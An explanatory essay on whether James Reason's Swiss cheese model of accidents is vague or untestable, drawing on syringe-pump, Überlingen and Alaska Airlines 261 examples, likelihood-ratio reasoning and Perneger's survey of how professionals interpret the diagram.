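# Are latent conditions and holes testable? Vagueness and inconsistent interpretation in the Swiss cheese model

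## The Swiss cheese model and the two objections to it

The Swiss cheese model is a way of explaining accidents in organisations that have several safeguards, such as hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it from the late 1980s to 2000 with help from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. The best-known version is in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a *British Medical Journal* paper that compares each safeguard to a slice of cheese with holes in it. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice blocks the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard reach a victim.

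Reason offered this as an alternative to what he called the person approach, in which managers find whoever made the mistake and blame, discipline or retrain them. He argued that people make errors even in the best organisations, so investigators should ask how and why the defences failed. The picture became popular. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who remembered a conference where six speakers in a row showed Swiss cheese diagrams.

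### The parts of the diagram

Two hospital syringe pumps can illustrate the general case. A syringe pump slowly pushes a plunger to give a patient a drug such as morphine over a whole day. British nurses used two small Graseby models that were easy to confuse. The MS16A ran in millimetres per hour and the MS26 in millimetres per 24 hours, according to *Review of the action set out in ‘Safer ambulatory syringe drivers’* from the UK health department (DHSC). Scotland had 23 reported incidents with small syringe pumps between 1989 and 1994, four of them fatal, according to *Guidelines for use of the MS26 daily rate syringe driver*. Nobody found a fault in the pumps in the fatal cases, which suggested that someone had set them up or used them incorrectly, or tampered with them. In 1994 the Department of Health issued a hazard warning about confusion between the two models.

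Suppose a ward keeps both models in one cupboard, and a patient needs 48 millimetres of syringe over 24 hours. The right setting is 48 on the MS26 and 2 on the MS16A. If a nurse who is used to the MS26 picks up an MS16A and sets it to 48, the patient gets a day's morphine in an hour.

In Reason's terms, the morphine is the hazard and the patient's death is the loss. He drew the layers between them as slices. This ward has three layers: a label on each pump giving its unit, a second nurse who checks every setting, and an hourly round to watch the patient's breathing. A hole is a weakness in a layer. Tonight the label has worn off, the second nurse signs the chart without looking, and the round is running late. The arrow in the drawing is the morphine's route through all three layers.

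Unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in Reason's model constantly open, close and move. The second nurse's lapse lasts a few seconds, and on most nights she would have caught the mistake, but the label has been worn for months.

Reason gives two reasons why holes appear. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, like the wrong setting and the careless signature, and their effect on the defences is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and may lie dormant for years. Suppose the hospital kept both pumps because replacing one model would have cost too much, and has left the ward a nurse short since the spring. These latent conditions make errors more likely, because a tired nurse can confuse two similar pumps. They also leave lasting holes in the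 defences, because nobody is free to do the second check properly. Reason adds that managers can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. Much of the later argument is about whether this claim is true.

One latent condition can open several holes at once. The missing nurse weakens both the second check and the hourly round. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's healthcare research agency, gives a surgical example. Hospitals use several checks to avoid operating on the wrong side of the body, but an emergency can defeat all of them together. An unconscious patient cannot help mark the site, the X-ray may get the wrong label in the rush, and the surgeon may never have seen the patient before the operation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Someone who sees only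 a row of separate slices could easily assume that the holes are independent.

The nurse's wrong setting is harder to place. Reason writes that active failures make holes in the defences, but setting a pump is not a defence, and the wrong setting is what released the morphine. One could count the nurse herself as a layer, since Reason says that some layers rely on people and lists surgeons and pilots. Her slip would then be a hole in that layer. One could also put the slip at the tail of the arrow. Reason does not settle the matter in the article, and the drawing does not help, since its only labels are "Hazards" and "Losses".

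### How the drawing changed between 1990 and 2000

Part of the trouble is that the model has been drawn in more than one way. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, drew five planes, one behind another, for the basic elements of any productive organisation: decision makers, line management, preconditions (reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce), productive activities, and defences. Only the defences exist to stop harm. According to Larouzee and Le Coze's *Good and bad reasons* (2020), a history of the model, Wreathall drew the planes and Reason added the holes one evening in a pub in 1987. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later contributed the cheese image.

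The pump death would run through all five planes of the 1990 drawing. Senior managers decide to keep both pump models, the training department never covers the difference between them, a tired nurse comes on shift, she sets the wrong rate, and the checks miss the error.

By 1997 Reason's planes no longer represented parts of the organisation, only a row of defences, all alike, between hazards and losses. He explained that it is often very hard to tell the productive parts of a system from the protective ones, since a pilot or an air traffic controller does both jobs. He moved the causes outside the row, drawing unsafe acts and workplace factors at right angles to the arrow to show that they act on the defences. In 2000 he simplified the drawing again for medical readers who were new to the subject, keeping the defences and removing the causal paths. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the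 2000 article separates active failures from latent conditions in its text but not in its drawing.

The historians list five versions of the Swiss cheese model, which they label Mk I and so on. The versions differ even in the direction in which they should be read. Tripod is a safety method that Reason and colleagues developed with money from Shell.

| Version | Drawing | Reading direction | Content |
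|---|---|---|---|
| Mk I (1990) | Perspective | Left to right | Five elements of a productive organisation |
| Mk II (1990) | Flat | Left to right | Adds the failure categories of the Tripod method |
| Mk X (1995) | Flat | Top to bottom | Two paths, one through human error and one through failed barriers |
| Mk III (1997) | Flat | Left to right and top to bottom | Undifferentiated defences, with causes drawn outside them |
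| Swiss cheese (2000) | Perspective | Right to left | Unlabelled slices between "Hazards" and "Losses" |

Apart from a trivial difference in reading direction, the drawings differ in content. In the 1990 drawing the pump ward has five slices, as every organisation does. In the 2000 drawing it has three, or four if the nurse counts as one. The managers' decision to keep both pumps is a hole in a slice in the 1990 version, a cause outside the slices in the 1997 version, and absent from the 2000 version. Two investigators who learned the model ten years apart could therefore disagree about this ward without either making a mistake.

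### From latent error to latent condition

Reason also changed his terms. In the late 1980s he wrote of latent errors, and in his 1990 paper of latent failures, which he defined as decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time. Both terms imply that someone upstream made a mistake. By 1997 he had switched to latent conditions on Wreathall's advice. Larouzee and Le Coze report from an interview that Wreathall thought a decision could create a latent condition without being an error. For example, a hospital with a fixed budget that buys a scanner instead of new pumps may have chosen well, even though it still has two pump models that are easy to confuse. By 2000 Reason was writing that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

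"Condition" is also a weaker word than "cause". Oxygen is a condition of every house fire, but nobody calls it the cause. The two pumps could sit in their cupboard for ten years without an overdose, and would contribute to one only alongside a slip, a missed check and a late round. This fits Reason's view from the start that each factor in a big accident is necessary but not sufficient by itself.

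The new term, "latent condition", is fairer to managers and probably more accurate, but it also covers much more. Investigators no longer have to show that somebody erred, only that some lasting feature contributed to the accident. Reason holds that all strategic decisions can introduce such features, so an investigator who looks for a latent condition will probably find one.

### Vagueness and untestability

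Critics have made two objections to the model that are easy to confuse. The first is that it is vague, because "slice", "hole" and "latent condition" have no fixed meaning, so two people can apply the model to the same death and identify different slices and holes. The second concerns the model's claim that accidents come from latent conditions combining with active failures. Critics argue that this is untestable because nothing that could happen would count against it. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it, even if nobody has made that observation.

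Vague claims are usually hard to test. Take "badly run wards have more overdoses". If a well-regarded ward has an overdose, a defender can conclude that it must have been badly run after all, and the overdose becomes the proof. (Usually, because extreme cases can still tell. If the worst ward anyone could name never had an overdose and the best had one a week, the claim would be in trouble however loose its wording.)

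Making a claim precise does not always make it testable, though. The claim that "before every overdose, at least one manager took a decision without which it would not have happened" has hardly a vague word in it, but no overdose could refute it, because some manager once decided to buy the pump and another hired the nurse. More precise terms would not change that. The claim that "wards that stock both pump models make more rate-setting errors per thousand infusions than wards that stock one" is just as precise, but anyone with the records could test it.

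So a defender of the model could answer one objection and still face the other. A glossary that fixed the meaning of "hole" would deal with the vagueness, but the model might still fit every accident.

Other critics, including Erik Hollnagel and Nancy Leveson, object that the model is too linear, with one arrow going through one row of barriers. This is a different kind of objection, because it assumes that the model has enough content to be wrong.

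Reason anticipated both problems in his 1990 paper. He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that live in a body without making it ill until something else goes wrong. But he called the terms of the comparison "still unacceptably vague" and said it was far from being a workable theory. The older theory that some individuals are accident-prone had failed when researchers found that the people with the most accidents kept changing. The pathogen idea would fail too, Reason wrote, if investigators could identify latent failures only in retrospect, in relation to one particular accident. To avoid that, researchers would have to find general indicators of an organisation's ill health and show that they correlate with accident liability across many kinds of system.

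His own figures in the paper do not meet it. They come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which analysed 180 event reports from nuclear utilities from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. By Reason's estimate, operators had initiated only about 8% of these. Most of the others came from maintenance or managers' decisions. That is a good reason to stop blaming operators, but all 180 reports are about something that had already gone wrong. Deficient procedures were the largest group of human performance problems, at 43%, and we can't tell whether they made an event more likely without a count of deficient procedures at plants where nothing happened.

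The same figures raise a question of reliability, which is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. When the measurement is a judgement, such as sorting causes into categories, the question is whether independent analysts make the same judgements (inter-rater reliability). Reason does not report whether a second team would have sorted the 387 causes in the same way. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Inspectors who rated every ward with a blue door as dangerous would agree with one another perfectly, so their ratings would be reliable but not valid. Perneger warns that the reliability and validity of his own questionnaire about the model are untested.

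Different evidence bears on each objection. Whether anything could refute the claim about latent conditions is first a question of logic, and Reason later conceded that no crucial experiment could reject the model. Surveys can show whether people interpret the diagram the same way. In Perneger's survey, respondents who said they knew the model well gave answers that matched his interpretation about two thirds of the time. Experiments can show whether trained analysts find the same holes in the same accident report, for instance when they use HFACS, a list of 19 cause categories designed to specify what the holes are. The condition Reason set in 1990 requires measurements taken before any accident, which Tripod Delta, the finished form of the Shell method, was meant to provide. Engineers have long used calculations with layers of protection, in which a "hole" is the probability that a safeguard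 fails when a hazard reaches it.

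## The argument that latent conditions can always be found

Suppose an inspector visits the pump ward a month before the overdose and finds two similar pumps in one cupboard, a worn label and an unfilled nursing post. An investigator who arrives the morning after the overdose would find the same things but report them as latent conditions that led to a death.

Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, raised this problem at a seminar for air safety investigators in Australia. Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

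1. The model sends investigators to look for latent conditions behind an accident.
2. Every organisation has latent conditions, so people who look will find some, with or without an accident.
3. Investigators will therefore find some after every accident, including an accident that the conditions had nothing to do with.
4. So finding them is poor evidence that they contributed, and a long record of finding them is poor evidence for the model.

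Young and colleagues worried mostly about how the model was used in practice. They thought industries had adopted it too rigidly, and that an investigation could become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was an ordinary human error. In a later paper with the same title, Shorrock, Young and Faulkner (2005) remarked that only Reason himself seemed to question how people used the model. He had written in 1997 that the search for contributions far from the accident in time and place may have gone too far.

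Reason would not have disputed the second step, since he assumed that latent conditions exist in all organisations, whatever their accident record. Larouzee and Le Coze report that when he wrote about "resident pathogens" in 1988, he already expected any accident analysis to find some, and deeper investigations to give them more weight. He concluded that managers should look for latent conditions before anything happens. The critics drew a different but compatible conclusion from the same premise, that finding latent conditions afterwards shows little.

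Safety theories in general are hard to refute with accidents. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study biases in safety management, point out that a major accident seems to prove the prevailing safety model wrong until somebody explains in hindsight how the accident fits it.

Reason did once change his model because of accidents. In the model, accidents came from latent conditions combining with active failures, so an accident without any active failure did not fit. Larouzee and Le Coze write that reports on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger persuaded Reason that such accidents happen, and in a 1993 drawing he added a path from management decisions straight to the defences. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, writes that both shuttle losses happened without an active failure, since no unsafe act by either crew contributed.

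It is good practice to change a theory when the evidence contradicts it, but this change left less evidence that could count against the theory in future. Only an accident with no latent condition would now do so, and such an accident is hard to imagine because Reason counts design deficiencies among the lasting holes in a defence. Suppose a rested, well-trained nurse, on a fully staffed ward that uses only one model of pump, misreads 48 as 84. An investigator can still ask why the pump accepted 84 without an alarm. For almost any accident, somebody can name a device or rule that would have prevented it and call its absence a latent condition.

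### The Überlingen collision with the facts changed

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling that airspace from Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians were working on the equipment, so the visual warning of a conflict between aircraft was off and the main telephone lines were down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and rang repeatedly, but could not get through because the backup line had also failed.

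When the Zurich controller noticed the conflict, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's on-board collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's system instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The international rules on which instruction to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory.

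Reason re-analysed this accident with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès in *Revisiting the 'Swiss cheese' model of accidents* (2006), a note for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation. Their long list of contributing conditions runs from the control room up to European regulation. The list is reasonable, but analysing a different night might have produced one just as long.

An investigator could have found latent conditions even if the facts had been different. If two controllers had been at their desks and both had missed the conflict, the investigator could have written that the company had never settled who was responsible for watching which aircraft. The latent condition would then have been two controllers with overlapping duties, which is nearly the opposite of having only one on duty. If the telephones had worked and nobody in Karlsruhe had called, the list could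 have included the lack of a procedure for warning a neighbouring centre. If the rules had clearly told pilots to obey the on-board system and the Tupolev's crew had still followed the controller, the airline's training would have been on the list. Each of these conditions is a lasting feature of some organisation.

Every item on the investigators' list has a mechanism, so the list is not arbitrary. Some of the mechanisms are very direct. With a clear rule in favour of the on-board system, for example, the Tupolev would probably have climbed. Nobody would blame the colour of the control room walls, because it could not plausibly cause a collision. But an experienced investigator can supply a plausible mechanism for most features of an air traffic company.

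Information about other nights would help more than a longer list of latent conditions. The company had tolerated a single controller at quiet times for years without a collision, so that practice alone does little to explain why aircraft collided on this night. It would be useful to know how often one controller had worked alone with the telephones down and the visual warning off. If this had happened every month, the combination was less dangerous than it looks, and investigators would have much less reason to blame it than if it had never happened before.

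### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that the Swiss cheese model is untestable, and people who say that it obviously works, often have different claims in mind. The model's users commonly believe all of these:

- Every accident has latent conditions behind it.
- More latent conditions make accidents likelier.
- Removing latent conditions prevents accidents.

The argument that latent conditions can always be found is an objection to the first claim. The other two claims can be true or false independently of it and of each other.

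As it stands, nothing could refute the claim that every accident has latent conditions behind it, because even a missing alarm can count as a latent condition. The claim would become refutable if people agreed on a limit to what counts.

Hopkins proposes limiting causes to those that somebody has the capacity to control. He uses "cause" in the lawyers' but-for sense, meaning an event or condition without which the accident would not have happened. He admits that there are infinitely many such causes. For example, an injured worker would have been safe if he had stayed at home that day. The limit excludes the worker's attendance, but it keeps much of what the critics complain about, because somebody can control the staffing budget, the choice of pumps, the alarm that the manufacturer left out and the international rules on collision warnings.

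Australia's transport safety investigators tried a stricter rule, under which a factor is contributing only if, roughly, the accident would probably not have happened without it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the country's aviation regulator objected to the standard of proof, though a state coroner and the head of a government review later found most of the regulator's criticism of the investigators' framework unwarranted. An explicit standard like this allows an investigator to report that no lasting feature qualified, which would refute the claim. But investigators judge what was probable when they already know the outcome, and hindsight makes most factors look more decisive than they were. A missing safeguard also passes the test easily, since a pump that refused any setting above 50, for example, would have prevented the nurse's setting of 84.

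A stricter rule would count only departures from a standard in force before the accident as latent conditions. The claim that every accident has latent conditions behind it could then turn out to be false. But the rule would exclude some of the most convincing examples.

Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80, crashed into the sea off California in 2000 after a large screw assembly in its tail wore out and failed. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traces how the interval between greasings of the screw grew. Douglas, the manufacturer, recommended 300 to 350 flight hours in the mid-1960s. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear on the screw grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550.

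Most people would call an eightfold increase in the greasing interval a clear latent condition. Yet Dekker writes that nobody broke a rule in making these changes, and the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks. (The last greasing before the crash may be an exception, since the recovered screw showed no sign that anyone had greased it properly.) A definition that counts only breaches of a standard would therefore miss the decisions to lengthen the intervals. But if any lasting feature that looks bad afterwards counts, every accident will have a latent condition. Nobody seems to have found a definition that includes a case like this and still allows some accidents to have no latent conditions.

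**More latent conditions make accidents more likely.** This claim compares places that have many latent conditions with places that have few, so it does not matter that every place has some. Doctors learn from measuring blood pressure even though everyone has it. Reason used the same comparison when he argued for general indicators of an organisation's health.

Larouzee and Le Coze list five hypotheses that Reason drew from the pathogen metaphor in 1988:

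- The more pathogens a system has, the likelier an accident.
- The more complex a system, the more pathogens it can contain.
- A simpler system with poor defences is more vulnerable to pathogens than a more complex system with good ones.
- The higher a person's rank, the greater that person's potential to create pathogens.
- People can detect pathogens beforehand, whereas active errors are hard to predict.

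These claims are much better than "every accident has latent conditions behind it", because we can say what evidence would count against each one. The first is false if organisations with more pathogens have no more accidents than similar organisations with fewer. The last has to be true for anyone to test the first properly, because a pathogen that people can recognise only after an accident can't be counted before it.

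The hypotheses about complexity can be tested only if somebody measures the pathogens and the defences separately, before looking at the accidents. Otherwise, if complex plants have more accidents than simple ones, a defender can say that the complex plants contain more pathogens, and if they have fewer, that they have better defences. The hypothesis about rank has a similar weakness if the evidence comes from accident reports. An investigator who works backwards from the nurse to the ward manager to the finance director will end with senior people, whether or not senior people create more of the trouble.

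To help predict accidents, a count of latent conditions would have to be high more often at sites that later have accidents than at sites that don't. Suppose inspectors score 1,000 sites for latent conditions, and 100 of them have a serious accident over the next few years. Without the scores, each site's chance of an accident is 10%. If 60% of the sites that have accidents had high scores, against 30% of the others, then 60 sites with accidents and 270 without had high scores. A site with a high score therefore has a 60 in 330 chance of an accident, or about 18%.

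The strength of the sign as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears among sites heading for an accident divided by how often it appears among the others. Here the ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. A 10% chance of an accident is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 2 gives odds of 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%. A high score is useful, but more than four in five high-scoring sites will still have no accident in the period.

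If every site has the sign, the ratio is 100% divided by 100%, which is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the chance stays at 10%. The critics make the same point in their fourth step, that if inspectors find latent conditions everywhere, finding one doesn't change the chance.

An investigator who visits only the places where something went wrong sees just half of the ratio. Suppose he finds a high score at 60 of the 100 accident sites. That sounds damning, but the meaning depends entirely on the sites he did not visit:

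| High scores at accident sites | High scores at other sites | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an accident, given a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 8% |

In the last row, the high score is mildly reassuring, and his reports would look exactly the same. This problem also applies to the nuclear utilities' 387 root causes, which all came from reports of things that had gone wrong.

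Visiting sites that had no accident is not quite enough either, because people look harder after an accident. An inquiry into a death may last a year, while a routine audit may take an afternoon. If the inquiry finds twenty latent conditions on one ward and the audit finds five on another, the first ward seems four times as bad, even if the two wards are identical. For a fair comparison, the same inspectors would have to spend the same time at every site, before anyone knows which sites will have accidents.

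Dekker's account of accidents also gives a more radical reason to doubt that a count would predict anything. He argues that in very safe systems, such as Western commercial aviation, accidents grow out of normal work by normal people, which looks like a string of failures only afterwards. Alaska Airlines mechanics greased the tail screw at night from the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain, reaching through panels barely large enough for one hand. The job was always like that, so nobody reported it. If Dekker is right, a site heading for an accident and a site that isn't will get similar scores, and the ratio will be close to 1.

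His own example is less discouraging than his argument, though, because the wear on Alaska's screw could be measured. In 1997 mechanics in Oakland found 0.040 inches of wear, exactly the permitted limit. Some days and shift changes later, a second check gave a more favourable figure, and the aircraft went back into service with the old parts. Nobody required mechanics to record these readings or track them between checks, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in them. The checks gave widely varying results, so a record would have been rough, but it might have shown the trend years before the crash.

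**Removing latent conditions prevents accidents.** A condition that every ward shares may still cause deaths, even though it doesn't help predict which wards will have accidents. Suppose every ward in the country keeps both pump models. The likelihood ratio of "keeps both models" is then exactly 1, and an inspector who finds both learns nothing about whether that ward is at higher risk than others. But if the health service withdrew one model everywhere, nurses could no longer confuse the two, and this would prevent some overdoses.

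So the critics' argument shows only that finding a latent condition after an accident is weak evidence that the condition mattered, not that latent conditions are harmless.

A condition can also predict accidents without causing them. Wards with untidy noticeboards may have more overdoses because untidiness and overdoses both go with overwork, but tidying the noticeboards would not prevent any overdoses. Hopkins makes a related distinction between the but-for causes of one accident and "statistical causes", as in "smoking causes lung cancer". For a statistical cause, the association must remain after attempts to rule out other explanations, and there must be a plausible account of how the cause works.

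The direct way to test a latent condition is to remove it in some places and not others. For example, researchers could take forty wards that keep two models of pump and withdraw one model from twenty of them, chosen at random. If those twenty wards make as many rate-setting errors as the rest, then mixing pumps was not doing much harm, however plausible it sounded as a latent condition. The researchers should name the condition and the outcome in advance. Otherwise a defender of the Swiss cheese model can always explain a failed test by pointing to another latent condition that nobody removed.

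Such a trial is difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose confusion between the pumps causes one serious overdose in 10,000 infusions, and each group of twenty wards gives 10,000 infusions during the trial. The expected number of overdoses in the wards that kept both pumps would be one, and the researchers could learn nothing from any plausible result. They would have to count a more common event, such as wrong settings that the second nurse catches. If these occur 5 times per 1,000 infusions, the wards with both pumps would have about 50. If the other wards had 25, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

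This only helps if caught errors and overdoses have the same causes. Dekker denies that incidents and accidents share causes in very safe systems, and he doubts that reports of small incidents can make such systems much safer. His doubt seems weak for the pumps, since a caught wrong setting and a fatal one begin with the same slip and differ only in whether the second check catches it. It is more serious for mid-air collisions, because an airline could halve its everyday errors without preventing the unusual combination of circumstances that leads to a collision.

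### Reason's concession

In the Eurocontrol note, Reason accepted part of the objection. Larouzee and Le Coze quote him as saying that the model's academic weakness is that it is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", and that no crucial experiment could be used to reject it. He adds that "it was never intended to be a scientific model on that level", a defence that most of the model's supporters have used since.

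He says the model shares the weakness with many others, "from Freud's to Endsley's". Mica Endsley is an engineer known for a model of situation awareness, which is roughly a pilot's or operator's grasp of what is going on around them.

The concession is fair for the claim that every accident has latent conditions behind it, but too generous to critics if it extends to the model's other claims. If accident sites and other sites scored the same for latent conditions, or if removing those conditions in a trial changed nothing, that would not refute the Swiss cheese diagram, but it would count heavily against the reason for using it.

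### Is the model a folk model?

Two years before the note, Hollnagel had co-written a well-known attack on theories that nobody can refute. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) accuse their own field, the study of people at work with machines, of relying on "folk models". These models, they say, replace one label with another instead of breaking a big idea into measurable parts. They are immune to falsification, and people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant for. The paper's main example is complacency in people who supervise automated equipment. If a pilot misses a warning, an investigator says the pilot was complacent, and the evidence for complacency is that the pilot missed the warning.

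Their reference list includes nothing by Reason, and the charge is not aimed at him, but some of it can still apply to his model. An investigator who uses an accident as proof that the conditions before it were dangerous is certainly reasoning in a circle. "The ward had a latent condition" may also be just another way of saying "the ward was short of a nurse". But Reason and his colleagues did try to break the idea down into types of failure that people could score, and a folk model in this sense has no such types. The model has also spread from nuclear power to aviation to surgery, but a wide range is a fault only if the model does badly in some of the new fields. Whether it does has to be settled with evidence from hospitals and airlines, not by calling it a folk model.

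The charge is still in dispute. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the profession, describes Dekker and Hollnagel's critique of situation awareness as "thoroughly debunked" by Raja Parasuraman, Christopher Wickens and Thomas Sheridan in 2008. They had replied that researchers should judge a concept such as mental workload by whether they can measure it and use it to predict how people will perform. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether such a concept can be falsified, because it is not a statement of fact.

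This reply is right about concepts, and Reason's defenders can use it, because no observation could refute either "workload" or "latent condition". But they must also accept what it says about measurement and prediction. The reply doesn't help them if nobody can score latent conditions before an accident and use the scores to predict better than chance.

### Is it enough for the model to be useful?

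Reason defends the model as a heuristic that should be judged as one. In 2008 he wrote that in safety work the truth is mostly unknowable and matters less than practical usefulness. This defence has some merit, since nobody tries to refute a checklist or a map of the London Underground. The Swiss cheese drawing has probably done good just by getting managers to ask about staffing before they discipline a nurse.

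But whether a heuristic is useful can be tested. One could give the same accident report to forty teams, teach the model to half of them, and ask independent experts which teams proposed better remedies. One would also want to look for harms, because this heuristic directs people away from the bedside and up the organisation, where they will always find something. That is a good correction for people who blame nurses for everything, but it may do harm when people already look upstream by habit, which was the complaint about witch-hunts.

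The defence also does not cover every claim its users want it to. Reason tells managers that they can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong. This is a factual claim, and managers may spend money on the strength of it, so they can fairly ask whether it is true.

A better reply is that prevention does not need proof of every causal link. If two pumps look alike but use different units, a sensible hospital gets rid of one without waiting for a trial. Hopkins similarly argues that preventing accidents requires only learning from the past how an accident might have been avoided and making the changes, not predicting the future. In his view, hindsight misleads people who want to allocate blame but is a virtue for people who want to draw lessons.

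This is convincing for the pumps, because the mechanism is short and the remedy costs little and removes the possibility of the error. It is much less convincing for a remedy like "improve the safety culture", where the path from the remedy to the patient is long and nobody would notice if it did nothing. Hopkins also relies on prediction more than he admits. He writes that recommendations from an investigation could be expected to reduce the likelihood of similar accidents, which is a forecast that can be wrong. Even if the last accident would not have happened without some condition, it doesn't follow that removing the condition will make the next one less likely, because the next one may happen in a different way.

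Limited budgets make this problem worse. A hospital that looks hard will find dozens of latent conditions and can afford to fix perhaps five. Advice to fix latent conditions doesn't help it choose the five, and in hindsight people will favour whichever ones were involved in the last death. To choose well, the hospital needs to know which conditions make accidents much likelier and which remedies work, so even a practical approach depends on the two testable claims.

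Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model differently. They argue that the looseness of the drawing is an advantage, because a regulator, an engineer and a director can interpret it in different ways and still use it to coordinate their work. They cite the poet Paul Valéry's maxim that what is simple is always wrong and what isn't simple is unusable. The maxim is too strong, because "Wards with both pumps make more setting errors" is simple, usable and possibly true.

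They also suggest that some critics have commercial motives, since consultants sell rival methods. That may be true, but Reason and Wreathall also ran a consultancy, and motives don't change the likelihood ratio.

Their point about coordination deserves more weight, because it could be correct even if the model explains nothing. People from different professions do need a shared reference, and a drawing with exact definitions might have put many of them off. But the same looseness lets people reinterpret a hole after an awkward result. People also can't coordinate around a drawing unless they agree on some of what it means. If a doctor and a hospital director resolve to close the holes, but the doctor is thinking of the careless second signature and the director is thinking of the staffing budget, they have agreed on less than they think.

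## Surveys of how professionals read the diagram

The doctor and the director who agree to close different holes are invented. Thomas Perneger, who worked on quality of care at the University Hospitals of Geneva, surveyed real professionals to find out whether they read the diagram differently. Two decades later, his seems to be the only survey of its kind.

### Perneger's quiz

Perneger offered a questionnaire called "the Swiss cheese quiz" at a journal's booth during the International Society for Quality in Health Care conference in Amsterdam in October 2004. He also put it online until January 2005, with links from the journal's and the society's web pages. After discarding 15 questionnaires that were empty, incomplete, duplicated or otherwise unusable, he had 159, of which 48 came from the conference and 111 from the internet.

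Perneger analysed only the 85 respondents who called themselves "very" or "quite" familiar with the model, because he wanted to know what people who believed they knew it understood by it. They came from 31 countries, and three quarters had worked in quality management in the previous five years. About nine in ten thought the model very or quite useful.

Respondents to the quiz saw the drawing from Reason's 2000 article with the words "hazards" and "losses" hidden. They were told that there were no right or wrong answers. They then answered questions about what a slice, a hole and the arrow represent, where an active error appears, and how to make health care safer. Each question came with five statements, and respondents ticked all they thought applied.

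There were right answers, of course. Perneger had decided beforehand which statements fitted the model, and he scored 23 of the 25: 11 that fitted and 12 that did not. He used Reason's older terms, so a "latent error" here is a latent condition and an "active error" is an active failure. These are the most telling results from Perneger's full list:

| Question | Statement | Ticked by | Perneger's key |
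|---|---|---|---|
| A slice is | a barrier that protects patients from harm | 71.8% | Right |
| A slice is | a procedure that alleviates the consequences of an error | 16.5% | Right |
| A hole is | a weakness in defences against error | 63.5% | Right |
| A hole is | a latent error | 32.9% | Right |
| A hole is | an unsafe act | 20.0% | Right |
| The arrow is | the path from hazard to patient harm | 48.2% | Right |
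| The arrow is | the series of events leading to a medical error | 60.0% | Not scored |
| The arrow is | the patient's trajectory through the health care system | 34.1% | Wrong |
| An active error is | one of the holes | 30.6% | Right |
| An active error is | the alignment of holes | 32.9% | Wrong |
| An active error is | the arrow itself | 28.2% | Wrong |
| An active error is | at the tip of the arrow | 28.2% | Wrong |
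| Care becomes safer by | plugging a hole | 89.4% | Right |
| Care becomes safer by | adding a slice | 31.8% | Right |

Almost all respondents agreed that plugging a hole makes care safer, and most thought of a slice as a barrier and a hole as a weakness. Reason wrote the 2000 article to explain how errors come to harm patients, yet respondents who said they knew the model disagreed about where the error is in the diagram. The alignment of the holes got 28 ticks, one of the holes got 26, the arrow and its tip got 24 each, and the arrow's origin got 10. "One of the holes" received only slightly more than the 22 or so ticks it would have got if respondents had spread all 112 at random across the five options.

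### What a score of two thirds means

The respondents scored 15.3 out of 23 on average, or 66.5%, with a range from 10 to 21. The scoring was generous, because respondents earned a point for ticking a statement that fitted the model and also for not ticking one that didn't. A blank form would therefore have scored 12 out of 23, or 52%.

On average, respondents ticked 5.3 of the 11 statements that fitted and 2.0 of the 12 that did not, so 10 of their 15.3 points came from boxes they left empty. A blank form would have scored 12, so their ticks gained them only 3.3 points out of a possible 11.

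Perneger compared the average with 11.5, the score expected from tossing a coin for every box. That comparison is fair, because random ticking gives an expected score between 11 and 12 however many boxes someone ticks. The respondents did know something about the model, but a good deal less than "two thirds right" suggests. On average, they ticked 48% of the statements that fitted it and 17% of those that didn't.

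The blank form is also a useful yardstick for the separate parts of the quiz:

| Part | Statements scored | Average score | Score of a blank form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Hole | 5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Arrow | 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Active error | 5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Making care safer | 5 | 4.1 | 3 |
| All | 23 | 15.3 | 12 |

Respondents scored slightly lower on the arrow and the active error than they would have by leaving the form blank. Each of these parts had only one right statement to tick, so a tick was more likely to lose a point than to win one. Still, the right statement about the arrow got more than twice as many ticks as the average wrong one. The score of 3.3 out of 5 looks better than the results for the slice and the hole, but it comes from the question that respondents answered almost at random.

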